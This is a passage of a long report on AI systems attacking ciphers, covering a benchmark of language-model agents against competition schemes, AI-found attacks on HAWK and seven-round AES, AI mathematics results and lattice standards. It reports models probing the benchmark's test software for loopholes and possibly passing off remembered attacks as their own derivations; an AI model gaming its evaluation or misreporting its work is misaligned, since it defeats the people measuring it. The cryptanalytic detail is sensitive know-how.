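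By February 2025, Gerault and colleagues had counted 238 works that cited Gohr's paper, 71 of them about neural distinguishers. The results on other ciphers are weaker. On Simon, a sister cipher of Speck, the networks did slightly worse than a difference table for one round fewer. The best network for GIFT-128 handled seven of 40 rounds with 55% accuracy, and the best for Ascon's 12-round permutation reached four rounds with 50.7%. The *SoK* survey covers roughly 20 primitives, but not AES.

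Some papers claimed much more. One reported that a small network could recognise the full version of the cipher GIFT-64 with over 90% accuracy, and that of another cipher, PRIDE, with 100%. Gerault and colleagues found that the paper didn't provide enough evidence for such a claim. Another network scored 92% on its training examples but 25% on new ones, which means it had memorised the training examples. A third result, 53% on 1,000 examples, could easily have been luck.

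Giving a network many ciphertexts at once also raises its accuracy. Gholizadeh Shahrbejari and Ebrahimi Atani (2026) warn in *Rich Input Representations in Neural Differential Cryptanalysis* that such inputs change how much data each example uses. At eight rounds of Speck32/64, one network reached 56.4% accuracy with 64 ciphertexts per example. Adding up an ordinary network's scores for 32 separate pairs should do about as well, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the network found a new pattern.

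These networks are tiny by current standards, and Gerault and colleagues suggest that larger ones might uncover subtler weaknesses. The evidence from Speck gives this limited support, since a network with one processing block did about as well at seven and eight rounds as one with ten. Data is also a limit. By the 1/ε² rule, ten million examples can reveal an edge of about one in 3,000, whereas a pair follows any given four-round trail through AES with probability at most 2^-150. If a cipher is pseudorandom, as the learning theorem requires, no network of any practical size will find a usable pattern.

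### What people still had to do

In all this work, people chose the kind of attack. Biham and Shamir thought of following differences, and the solvers found better trails for this attack. Gohr acknowledged that manual cryptanalysis had defined the learning task, shaped the overall attack and extended the networks to more rounds. Gohr also designed the technique of learning from wrong keys.

Machines have gradually taken over more of the steps in cryptanalysis. Solvers now choose message differences for SHA-256, and one automated system picks the plaintext difference for a neural distinguisher and trains the network without cipher-specific adjustments. But solvers only optimise within a family of attacks that a person has specified, and networks only find statistical bias that the cipher already has. Neither had produced a new family of attacks by the time language-model agents began to work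 on ciphers.

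## Experiments in which language models attack ciphers

A language-model agent can read a cipher's specification, choose an attack, write the program and run it. It can therefore attempt the steps that people had to do themselves when using solvers and neural networks. In July 2026, a benchmark measured how well five models attack published schemes, and Anthropic released two attacks by its own model that improved on the best work of human experts.

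### A benchmark built from competition entries

CryptanalysisBench, by Fluri and colleagues, contains 191 schemes in two tiers, most of them from four NIST competitions. Tier 1 holds the 49 schemes with known practical breaks, and Tier 2 holds the 142 without one. A challenge set adds seven well-known ciphers, including AES and ChaCha, each reduced to about the highest number of rounds for which an attack is known, though that attack is still too slow to run.

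An agent gets the scheme's source code and two hours in a sealed-off computing environment. A separate environment holds the secrets and answers only the queries that the security game allows. Each model had two attempts at each scheme.

| Model | Tier 1 schemes broken (of 49) | Tier 2 schemes broken at full strength | Tier 2 schemes broken in any version, including weakened ones |
|---|---|---|---|
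| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 8 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 9 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 10 | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 12 | 61 |

Tier 1 scores range from 65% to 86%, and about 78% of each model's breaks in that tier exploited the design rather than a programming mistake. Many of these designs were very weak. For example, the hash function Khichidi-1 reduces all the input it has processed to 32 bits, so an attacker who tries about 65,000 messages can expect to find two that collide. All five models broke it and 23 other schemes.

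When a model failed on Tier 1, it had usually found the right weakness but run out of time to turn it into a working program. The researchers therefore gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per scheme instead of two. Its Tier 1 score rose from 42 to 47, and it broke SIKE after 8.9 hours using the attack that Castryck and Decru had published. It also broke 21 Tier 2 schemes at full strength, up from 12, but most of the nine extra breaks exploited flaws in the code.

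Older models did far worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the Tier 1 schemes and Sonnet 4.5 broke nine, while Opus 4.6 broke 30. The researchers could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, because those models' safeguards blocked the work.

When a full-strength scheme looked secure, most models spent their remaining time probing the test software for loopholes. GPT-5.5 did this most, running hundreds of scripted sessions at a time. Opus 4.8 instead built its own copy of the scheme, tried a real attack and reported that it had failed.

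### SpoC and KINDI

Only two of the full-strength breaks in the two-hour runs exploited a flaw in the design itself, and both appear to be new.

SpoC encrypts a message and adds a tag that reveals tampering. It loads the key and a nonce (a number meant for only one message) into an internal state, then scrambles the state with a fixed public procedure. Anyone can run that procedure backwards, so the key is safe only while part of the state stays hidden. The 128-bit version skips the opening scramble if the message and its accompanying data are both empty. An attacker who can choose the nonces asks for encryptions of an empty message and a single block. Together, the replies reveal the whole state after one scramble, and running the procedure backwards gives the key.

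Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same two queries. Earlier published attacks either worked only on versions with fewer steps or needed large amounts of data against a smaller variant. A longer scramble would not have stopped the new attack, because the attacker reverses it.

KINDI is a scheme for encrypting a random secret with a public key. An attacker can alter a ciphertext slightly, send it on, and see whether the receiver still recovers the same secret. The outcome depends on the private key, so enough altered ciphertexts reveal it. Designers usually prevent this by having the receiver encrypt the recovered secret again and reject the ciphertext if the result doesn't match it. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time, relying on a lemma that only one ciphertext could yield a given secret. The lemma is false, because some small changes to a ciphertext leave the recovered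 secret the same. Cryptographers know this kind of mistake well, but nobody seems to have noticed it in KINDI.

### Recall or rediscovery

Nearly every Tier 1 attack has been published, so a model may have read about it in training. The rules barred agents from searching for known attacks, and the researchers read the logs for signs that a model was remembering one. Some signs were obvious. On the cipher TRIAD, Mythos 5 wrote that "it was broken, known attacks exist", then added that it had to work from first principles. The rule against searching may lead a model to present a remembered attack as its own derivation, and the logs aren't always enough to tell which it was.

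The Korean signature scheme AIMer provides a better test because Alex Biryukov and colleagues published an efficient attack on its core function in May 2026, after the models' reported training data ended. The attack applies if somebody misuses the scheme by combining one secret with many different public starting values. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 recovered the secret from 25 starting values by combining equations in a way that the paper does not contain. The published attack needs only 11 starting values. None of the six models tested found its algorithm, even when they had enough starting values for it to require the least computation.

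The models were therefore probably not recalling the paper. The result also suggests a limit to their ability, since they worked out an elementary attack but not the new algorithm that made the human attack much stronger.

Having the relevant paper did not always help. When the researchers gave an agent the published attack on the scheme pqsigrm, it pursued the computationally demanding key recovery described there. Without the paper, it had found a forgery that required much less computation.

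### Weakened versions that break for the wrong reason

Many full-strength schemes in Tier 2 may have no practical attack, so the researchers also tested three weakened versions of each. For AES they used four, five and six rounds. For schemes with no conventional way to weaken them, they had Opus 4.8 propose smaller parameters, so that an attack should take 2^30 to 2^40 operations on the easiest version and 2^60 to 2^80 on the hardest. It is hard to confirm that a weakened scheme has the intended difficulty.

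Some of the changes also introduced new flaws. The weakened version of the hash function Twister did not process the end of its input, so messages that differed only in their last words had the same hash. Eight or nine of each model's wins relied on such flaws.

Excluding these and other spurious wins, Mythos 5 broke 38 of the easiest versions but only about eight of the hardest. The other four models each broke roughly one of the hardest. Even the real cryptanalysis depends on the reduced parameters, so a high score on weakened versions does not mean that the full schemes are close to being broken.

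### HAWK and the lattice isomorphism problem

Anthropic's attack on HAWK exploits a weakness in HAWK's design and applies to every key size. HAWK relies on the lattice isomorphism problem, in which an attacker knows that two lattices have the same shape and must find the rotation that carries one onto the other. One of HAWK's lattices is the grid of whole-number points, in 512 dimensions for HAWK-256. The secret key is a set of arrows that generate this grid. The public key gives only the arrows' lengths and the angles between them.

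The two long arrows from the opening section, (5,7) and (7,10), give a small example. Their squared lengths are 74 and 149. Multiplying matching coordinates and adding gives 5 × 7 + 7 × 10 = 105, which, together with the lengths, fixes the angle between the arrows. The public key would be the numbers 74, 105 and 149, and anyone who finds two whole-number arrows that produce them can sign. Finding them is easy in two dimensions, since 74 is a sum of two squares only as 25 + 49, and 149 only as 49 + 100. In hundreds of dimensions, the known methods take far too long.

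An automorphism is a symmetry of the lattice that moves every lattice point onto a lattice point without changing any distances. Graph paper, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn or a reflection. HAWK's structure makes a few symmetries public, but these don't help an attacker. The grid has vastly more, called nontrivial automorphisms, but an attacker who sees only lengths and angles doesn't know where the grid's axes lie and so can't write them down.

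Finding the right reflection helps because it leaves some points in place. In HAWK, these fixed points form a lattice with half as many dimensions that still contains the information needed to rebuild the key. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved in *HAWK* that a known nontrivial automorphism would halve the scheme's bits of security, but they did not show how to find one.

### The missing step

Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe how Claude Mythos Preview supplied it. For HAWK-256, the attack works as follows:

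1. The secret key B is a small table whose entries are lists of 256 numbers. Flipping the sign of every second number in each list gives a related table B′. The attacker knows neither table, but the combination V = B⁻¹B′ satisfies a set of linear equations that anyone can write down from the public key. The whole-number solutions form a new lattice with 256 dimensions instead of 512, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
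2. This new lattice is almost a plain grid, with a spacing of 1 along about half its axes and √2 along the rest. An algorithm that Léo Ducas designed for hidden grids, suitably adapted, finds all 258 of the shortest vectors. A check for odd and even entries picks out V and its negative.
3. V gives the attacker a nontrivial automorphism. The method of van Gent and Pulles then produces the lattice of fixed points, and another run of Ducas's algorithm on that lattice returns a key that can sign.

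Such algorithms repeatedly find the shortest vector in smaller pieces of a lattice, and the size of these pieces determines how much computation they need. The usual rule of thumb is that a piece of dimension d takes about 2^(0.292d) operations. The best earlier attack on HAWK-256 needed pieces of dimension 211, or about 2^62 operations, while the new one needs pieces of dimension 129, or about 2^38. Anthropic's announcement gives a slightly higher figure for the earlier attack, 2^64.

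HAWK-256 exists only as a challenge for attackers. Straznickas and Weis recovered the keys of two instances, each within a few hours on a 96-core server. For the sizes meant for real use, they calculate that the number of basic logic operations needed for an attack falls from 2^150 to at most 2^108 for HAWK-512, and from 2^288 to at most 2^182 for HAWK-1024.

These reductions fall short of halving the exponents because the proof allows for millions of calls to the shortest-vector routine. A less cautious estimate, using the HAWK designers' method, gives about 2^81 and 2^147 operations, much closer to half of the original exponents. A million machines each performing a trillion of these operations a second would complete 2^81 in under a month, but the estimate leaves out memory access. Nobody has reported trying the attack on HAWK-512.

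### What became of HAWK

NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* still lists HAWK among the nine third-round candidates, but notes that the submission team has withdrawn it. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack. HAWK was the only lattice scheme left in that competition. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of workshop slides, notes that many people had seen HAWK as a successor to Falcon, an earlier lattice signature scheme that NIST chose to standardise. The attack does not work on Falcon.

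Experts had come very close to finding the attack themselves. Van Gent told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that, looking back, only one modest step had been missing. Ducas and Pulles, both members of the HAWK team, had helped to create two of the tools that the attack combines. Other cryptographers were also working on the problem, and Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) had posted a separate analysis, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, in June.

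The sign flip is a standard symmetry of the number system that HAWK uses. Straznickas and Weis know of no earlier attack of this type that used it, because researchers had concentrated on a different symmetry, complex conjugation. In its report on the previous round, NIST noted that existing techniques did not seem to apply to HAWK's number system and encouraged further study.

The person who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic describes that person's input as project management, such as advising the model how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another kept pursuing it and eventually convinced the first. The attack, which ended a candidate's chances, took about 60 hours to find, develop and check, and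 cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for the model.

### A shortcut through seven-round AES

The other attack refines the 2013 meet-in-the-middle attack on seven-round AES, in which the attacker guesses some key bytes and looks up the result in a table prepared in advance.

Each byte that the attacker doesn't have to guess makes the search 256 times smaller. In 2010, Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir eliminated a byte on the input side. That byte affected only the order of the 256 values in each table entry, so they ignored the order. Claude eliminated a byte on the output side, which is harder because the byte acts through an S-box and changes the values themselves.

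The solution relies on the S-box's use of reciprocals. The attacker can compare two ciphertexts to cancel the unknown key byte, then undo the simple step that follows the reciprocal. That leaves a difference between two reciprocals, 1/a − 1/b, but the table holds the difference b − a. AES uses its own 256-member number system, but ordinary fractions show how the two differences are related.

Suppose the unknown value a is 3, and the values to compare with it are 4, 5 and 9. The attacker can calculate 1/(1/3 − 1/4), which is 12, and similarly 7.5 and 4.5. The table holds the differences between a and the other values, which are 1, 2 and 6, and their reciprocals are 1, 1/2 and 1/6. Each of the attacker's numbers is nine times the matching reciprocal, plus three. In general, the multiplier is a² and the amount added is a. The attacker knows neither, but subtracting one number from another removes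 the added amount, and dividing one such result by another removes the multiplier. The attacker's numbers give (12 − 7.5)/(7.5 − 4.5) = 1.5, which matches the (1 − 1/2)/(1/2 − 1/6) = 1.5 from the table's reciprocals.

Such a ratio is the same for every value of a, so the attacker can use it as a fingerprint and look it up in the table without guessing the key byte. The actual fingerprint combines all the values in a way that does not depend on their order, because the attacker's list and the table's list are in different orders. Anthropic named the technique the Möbius Bridge.

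Calculating the fingerprint in the obvious way takes so long that it cancels the whole gain. Nasr and Carlini describe further shortcuts, also found by Claude, that reduce the attack to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 operations. The paper's baseline is the 2013 attack, which takes 2^99 operations and 2^105 chosen plaintexts. The new attack is therefore about 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one counts work that isn't encryption.

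Collecting the plaintexts is still the larger obstacle, so a fairer comparison adjusts both attacks to minimize the largest of data, time and memory. That figure falls from 2^99 to 2^96.3, so the improvement is closer to sixfold. The same trick can't remove another guess, because every other unknown byte passes through AES's column mixing.

### Prompts and checking

A researcher built software that let Claude propose and test ideas, then asked it for a better attack on AES. Claude hardly tried at first, and the early runs ended with messages such as a report that the search had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Claude then rewrote its setup to look for new ideas and began to make progress on six rounds of AES.

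The researcher next suggested seven rounds and sent only three substantive prompts over three days. In these, the researcher rejected simple attacks, refused to let the model switch to an easier cipher, and urged it to keep looking for hard results. The model then found the Möbius Bridge and refined it over a few more days. By the end it had produced about a billion tokens (word fragments), which again cost roughly $100,000.

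Anthropic calls this discovery almost entirely autonomous, which is accurate of the mathematics, but the researcher chose the target and kept the model working on it. The early runs suggest that the model would otherwise have stopped.

The AES attack took longer to check than to discover. It requires 2^89 operations, which is too many to run, so two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack is easier to check because it produces a working key, which anyone can test.

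They tested parts of the attack separately. They tried all 2^32 values of four key bytes, and only the correct value gave a matching fingerprint. They also ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. On real seven-round AES they recovered 50 keys out of 50, but they used knowledge of the key to build the one table entry that should match and to supply the rare pair of plaintexts that a real attacker would have to find among 2^105. A computer-checked proof covers the chance of false matches on random data. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* notes that these tests do not prove the complete attack. However, the untested parts come unchanged from the 2013 paper, so a serious error is unlikely.

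### LEA, Serpent and other ciphers

The Möbius Bridge depends on the algebra of the AES S-box, so it is little evidence about the security of ciphers built from addition, rotation and XOR. Mythos Preview's attack on LEA, one of these ciphers, was a much larger advance. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 operations. The new attack needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts (about 17 gigabytes) and runs on a desktop computer. When Anthropic announced it, the researchers were still working out why some keys are harder to recover and whether the method extends to 14 rounds.

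The model also found a practical attack on six of Serpent's 32 rounds. The published attack needed more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts and 2^90 decryptions. Serpent came second to AES in NIST's original competition, and its many rounds give it a wide security margin. The model improved attacks on the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten.

### Known tools and unreported failures

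None of these experiments broke a standard cipher at full strength. Most of the successes came from applying existing methods more thoroughly than experts had. The HAWK attack joined two published results with one new step, and the AES attack did for the output side what cryptographers had done for the input side in 2010. The KINDI attack exploited a familiar kind of mistake.

New combinations of known mathematics also broke SIKE and Rainbow. AES is better protected against a search for such combinations than a young public-key scheme, because experts have spent decades trying to combine the known methods against it. By November 2026, Anthropic's unreleased models had gone further, producing theoretical attacks on problems behind the new lattice standards.

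The success rate of such searches is harder to estimate. Anthropic described the HAWK and AES results as the strongest it had found, but did not say how many ciphers its models had attacked without success. The $100,000 figures cover only the two successful projects, so they can't be used to calculate the average cost of finding a new attack. If Anthropic had also spent $100,000 on each of eighteen failed attempts, for example, the average cost per success would be about $1 million.

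The benchmark results do include failures, among them 386 tasks that Mythos 5 failed both when it had two hours and when it had sixteen. But sixteen hours is much less than the 60 hours the HAWK attack took, and nobody told the benchmark's agents to keep working when they decided that a cipher was secure.

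## What AI's results in mathematics suggest about future attacks

In the second half of 2026, AI systems settled problems in mathematics and computer science that had been open for decades. None of the proofs described here is an attack on a cipher in use, but The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that they worried leading cryptographers. The concern is that a system that can solve such problems may also find flaws in algorithms that experts have long considered sound, as Roberts explained in *A ‘Mathpocalypse’ is freaking out cyber and finance experts* (2026).

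### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the satisfiability problem that SAT solvers handle, restricted to conditions that each involve at most three true-or-false variables, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Trying every setting of n variables takes 2^n attempts. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that needs only about 1.618^n steps, which is still exponential.

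In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is the conjecture that there is a fixed number c, greater than 1, such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least c^n steps on its hardest inputs. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms. For example, an algorithm that took 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis but not P ≠ NP, because it would still be slower than any polynomial-time algorithm.

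An attacker can write the search for a cipher's key as a 3-SAT problem, so a fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT would break every cipher with a short, reusable key.

The hypothesis is false. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own. OpenAI's algorithm counts all the solutions of a formula in about

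2^(n × log log n / √log n)

steps, leaving out a constant factor in the exponent. As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, so the algorithm eventually beats c^n for every c above 1. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that the computer-checked version has a slightly weaker bound, with log log n squared, but this also refutes the hypothesis.

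People soon found simpler proofs. Shiva Kintali's version breaks the formula into simpler ones, in which each variable appears in a limited number of conditions, and then solves those algebraically. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, as Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

### Where the new algorithm starts to help

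The table below shows how slowly the exponent falls. It uses base-2 logarithms and sets the missing constant to 1. At every size, the figure would be 100% for exhaustive search and 69% for the 1985 algorithm.

| Number of variables (n) | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 65,536 | 100% |
| 1 million | 97% |
| 2^64 | 75% |
| 2^256 | 50% |
| 2^131072 | 5% |

By this formula, the new algorithm would overtake the 1985 one at about 2^86 variables, far more than any computer can store. The actual algorithm needs much larger inputs still. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the OpenAI paper's parameters to calculate when it stops trying every possible setting. The version in the main text is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A version in an appendix, which achieves the stated bound, is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071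 variables and clauses (conditions), a number with 39,457 digits. Anthropic's algorithm is also galactic, since it beats exhaustive search only above 10^10000 variables, according to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*.

A much better algorithm of this kind might still not threaten AES. In a 3-SAT formula, every intermediate bit of the encryption needs its own variable, so a formula for AES-128 has tens of thousands of variables even though the key has only 128 bits. With 30,000 variables, an algorithm with an exponent of 1% of n would take 2^300 steps, while trying every key takes 2^128. The exponent would have to be below about 0.4% of n for the algorithm to be faster than trying every key.

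The refutation mainly affects theory. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems need a certain amount of time, and Szeider points out that all those arguments now start from a false premise. The problems may still be hard. The refutation also implies that if the circuit that computes an idealised cipher grows only in proportion to the key length, the cipher's bits of security cannot keep growing in proportion too. This does not affect AES at its three fixed key sizes. Researchers have also derived theoretical attacks on lattice problems from the refutation.

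### Matrix multiplication

Many algebraic attacks end with a large system of linear equations. If most of the coefficients are nonzero, solving N equations takes roughly as long as multiplying two N-by-N tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about N^3 steps, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes about N^2.81. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, and in November it proved that no method can have a lower one, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

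Some designers had already allowed for an exponent of 2. This is common for hash functions with clean algebra, such as Poseidon and its relatives, because their designers wanted estimates that would hold despite any future improvement. For a system with N = 2^40, an exponent of 2 gives 2^80 steps and 9/4 gives 2^90, so these designers were more cautious than they needed to be.

By contrast, estimates based on Strassen's method fall from about 2^112 steps to 2^90 for the same system. This reduction is only theoretical unless the new method is efficient at that size. The earlier methods with exponents well below Strassen's were faster only for matrices too large to arise in practice.

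The number field sieve and Beullens's attack on Rainbow don't depend on this exponent. Most coefficients in their equations are zero, and special methods solve such systems in a little more than N^2 steps without multiplying large tables. The estimates for factoring RSA keys therefore stay the same.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis describes how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof built with Claude over about 41 days. *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (Hutchison, 2026) reports that the computer-checkable version has 17 million lines and that the maintainers of the checking tool certified it the next day. Anthropic also proved the generalized version of the hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

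The result makes theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then..." unconditional, though it sounds more threatening because RSA keys are made from secret primes. One such theorem concerns a test for whether a number is prime, which repeats a short calculation with different starting values. If the generalized hypothesis is true, a number n that passes for every starting value up to 2(ln n)² must be prime. Each prime in a 2,048-bit RSA key would need about a million values. Software normally tries a few dozen random ones and accepts a negligible risk of error.

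This test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, so the proof doesn't help anyone factor an RSA key. Attackers also didn't need to wait for the proof, because if an efficient factoring algorithm had depended on the hypothesis, they could have run it decades ago and checked the factors by multiplying them. Cook (2026) argues more broadly in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that proving a widely believed theorem won't break encryption, because an attack needs a new idea.

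### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that turn each point in space into another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the formulas stretch or shrink the space around a point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomials can undo the formulas. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

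A counterexample of this kind is short. To check it, a mathematician calculates the determinant and confirms that the formulas send two different points to the same place. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

The same is true of a secret key, but a key is chosen at random, so there is no pattern to reason from. The counterexample is more like a structural flaw, such as the symmetry that Claude exploited in HAWK. In both cases, a model had to find something short in a space too large to search, and anyone could then confirm that it worked. The counterexample is therefore better evidence that AI could find attacks than the other three results are, even though the conjecture has no connection with any cipher.

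### From open problems to ciphers

The chance that AI breaks a particular cipher is the chance that the cipher has a usable weakness, multiplied by the chance that AI would find that weakness if it exists. AI's record in mathematics is strong evidence about the second number and much weaker evidence about the first. Suppose a cipher has a 10% chance of containing a usable weakness. If AI raised the chance of finding it within ten years from 5% to 50%, the chance of a break would rise from 0.5% to 5%, but no improvement in AI's mathematical ability could raise it above 10%.

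The results do bear a little on the first number, because experts had misjudged which statements were true. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that people's belief in the conjecture had probably limited their progress. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes a result in quantum computing that was the opposite of what most researchers had expected, and recalls that many had doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, which turned out to be true. Confidence that factoring or elliptic-curve problems are hard is also an expert judgement about an unproved statement, and people who think no attack exists may miss one because they don't look hard for it.

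These surprises don't show how often cryptographers are wrong about a scheme's security, though. Researchers choose famous problems partly because the answer is uncertain, and surprising answers attract the most attention. Cryptographers also have a strong incentive to attack the schemes they believe in, whereas mathematicians seldom have such an incentive to disprove a conjecture they believe.

Many past breaks were short enough for the kind of search AI now excels at. The attack on SpoC needed two queries, and the one on HAWK added one step to published work. A model can also test such attacks without waiting for an expert.

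An improved algorithm, however, may be useless for inputs of practical size, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was. OpenAI's October results included another example, an algorithm that multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps. The best previous method needed about n log n. For numbers with a trillion binary digits, the formula gives a saving of less than one part in a trillion. Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, but expected people to find some once they understood the ideas.

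A mathematician can succeed by either proving or disproving a conjecture, but an attacker can break a cipher only if it has a weakness.

P versus NP also remains open, and AI's progress has been towards proving that P and NP differ, which cryptography requires. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded as a warm-up for it since the 1970s. The proofs show that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, has no polynomial-size formula-like circuit built from additions and multiplications. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, by the bounds in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) and ignoring constants, Anthropic's proof shows only that around 2^20 operations are needed, while the best known method takes about 2^1000. Bounds this weak are far from guaranteeing that a cipher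 is secure.

A rumour in early December concerned a different question, whether ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. A proof that they can would imply a polynomial-time method for factoring. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, denied that the company had such a proof.

Sceptics can also point to AI results that relied on human methods. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how plentiful its rational points are, from at least 29 to at least 32. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. These curves are defined over the rational numbers rather than the finite fields used in cryptography,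 so the records don't threaten any keys.

But AI is not limited to techniques humans already know. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, told Aaronson that the AI's proof used a "completely new bizarre code". The breaks of SIKE and Rainbow suggest that an attacker may not need that much originality.

### The gap in OpenAI's list

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results from many areas of mathematics. None was about cryptography, and Birch (2026) found this absence conspicuous in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*. OpenAI might not have tried cryptographic problems, might have tried and failed, or might have succeeded and withheld the results.

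A problem's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model tried and failed to solve it. Aaronson (2026) was surprised that the list did not include the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a well-known problem about the limits of quantum computers, and assumed that OpenAI had tried it. About a month later, a startup using an unreleased Claude model announced a proof.

There is now direct evidence that labs select what they publish. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported around the start of December that Chen had told OpenAI researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography, which suggests that some had been doing so. In their statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld details of the weaknesses they had found and did not say whether OpenAI had found any of them before it released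 the October list.

Labs publish few of their failures, so a list of solved problems makes AI look more reliable than it is. They also withhold some cryptographic successes, so the list understates the danger to ciphers. In late November, Cook could still give a reason to doubt that the labs were hiding a break in public-key cryptography. Since the companies' statement, the lack of a published attack has been weaker evidence that a scheme is safe, particularly for RSA and elliptic curves.

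## Lattice standards: the cost of known attacks and the AI results of 2026

When Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their discoveries in December, they advised everyone to move faster to NIST's post-quantum standards. The two main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on structured lattices. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare. In 2026, people working with AI found several new attacks on the problems behind these standards. None of them reduces the computation needed to break the sizes in use, but one shows that a quantum computer could in principle exploit the structure that makes the standards efficient.

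### Learning with errors

ML-KEM hides its private key in a list of slightly wrong equations. A small example comes from 科学なるほど新聞's *格子暗号（量子コンピュータでも解くのが難しいとされる「格子の問題」を使う暗号）とは？* (2026), a Japanese explainer. The secret numbers are a = 2 and b = 3, and the public sees four equations:

- 2a + 3b = 14
- a + 4b = 13
- 3a + b = 9
- 5a + 2b = 15

The right-hand sides are off by 1, −1, 0 and −1. Solving the first two equations by elimination gives the wrong answer, a = 3.4 and b = 2.4, because elimination multiplies the errors too. Finding the secret from such equations is called learning with errors (LWE), a problem Oded Regev introduced in 2005.

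With two unknowns, an attacker can try small values until the errors all look small. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the standard, has 512 secret numbers between −3 and 3, which allows about 2^1437 combinations. It also keeps only the remainder of each right-hand side after division by 3,329, so an attacker learns nothing from the size of the result.

Anyone can use the public equations to send the key's owner a bit. Adding the first and third equations gives 5a + 4b = 23, which is off by one. To send a 0, the sender sends this equation with a little extra error. To send a 1, the sender also adds about half of 3,329 to the right-hand side. The owner knows that 5a + 4b is really 22, so they read the bit as 0 if the number received is close to 22 and as 1 if it is far away.

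### The module version

ML-KEM saves space by grouping the unknowns into lists of 256 and treating each list as a polynomial, with the rule that x^256 equals −1. The public key is then

t = As + e,

where s and e are short lists of polynomials with small coefficients, and A is a square table of random polynomials. Multiplying by x produces the shift and sign flip that ML-KEM uses to fill in its tables, so one polynomial equation stands for 256 ordinary ones. For ML-KEM-512, A has four polynomials, or 1,024 numbers, where plain LWE would need 262,144. This is the module version of LWE.

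The degree is the length of the lists, and the rank is the number of polynomials in s. In ML-KEM, the degree is always 256, and the rank is 2, 3 or 4, depending on the security level.

ML-DSA has the same degree and a larger modulus, 8,380,417. Its tables are 4 × 4, 6 × 5 or 8 × 7. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* explains that its public key also consists of noisy equations, except that the signer drops the lowest bits of each number in t to save space. A signature is a short vector that satisfies equations that depend on the message. Such a vector is easy to produce with the secret and hard to produce without it.

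### Blocks and sieves

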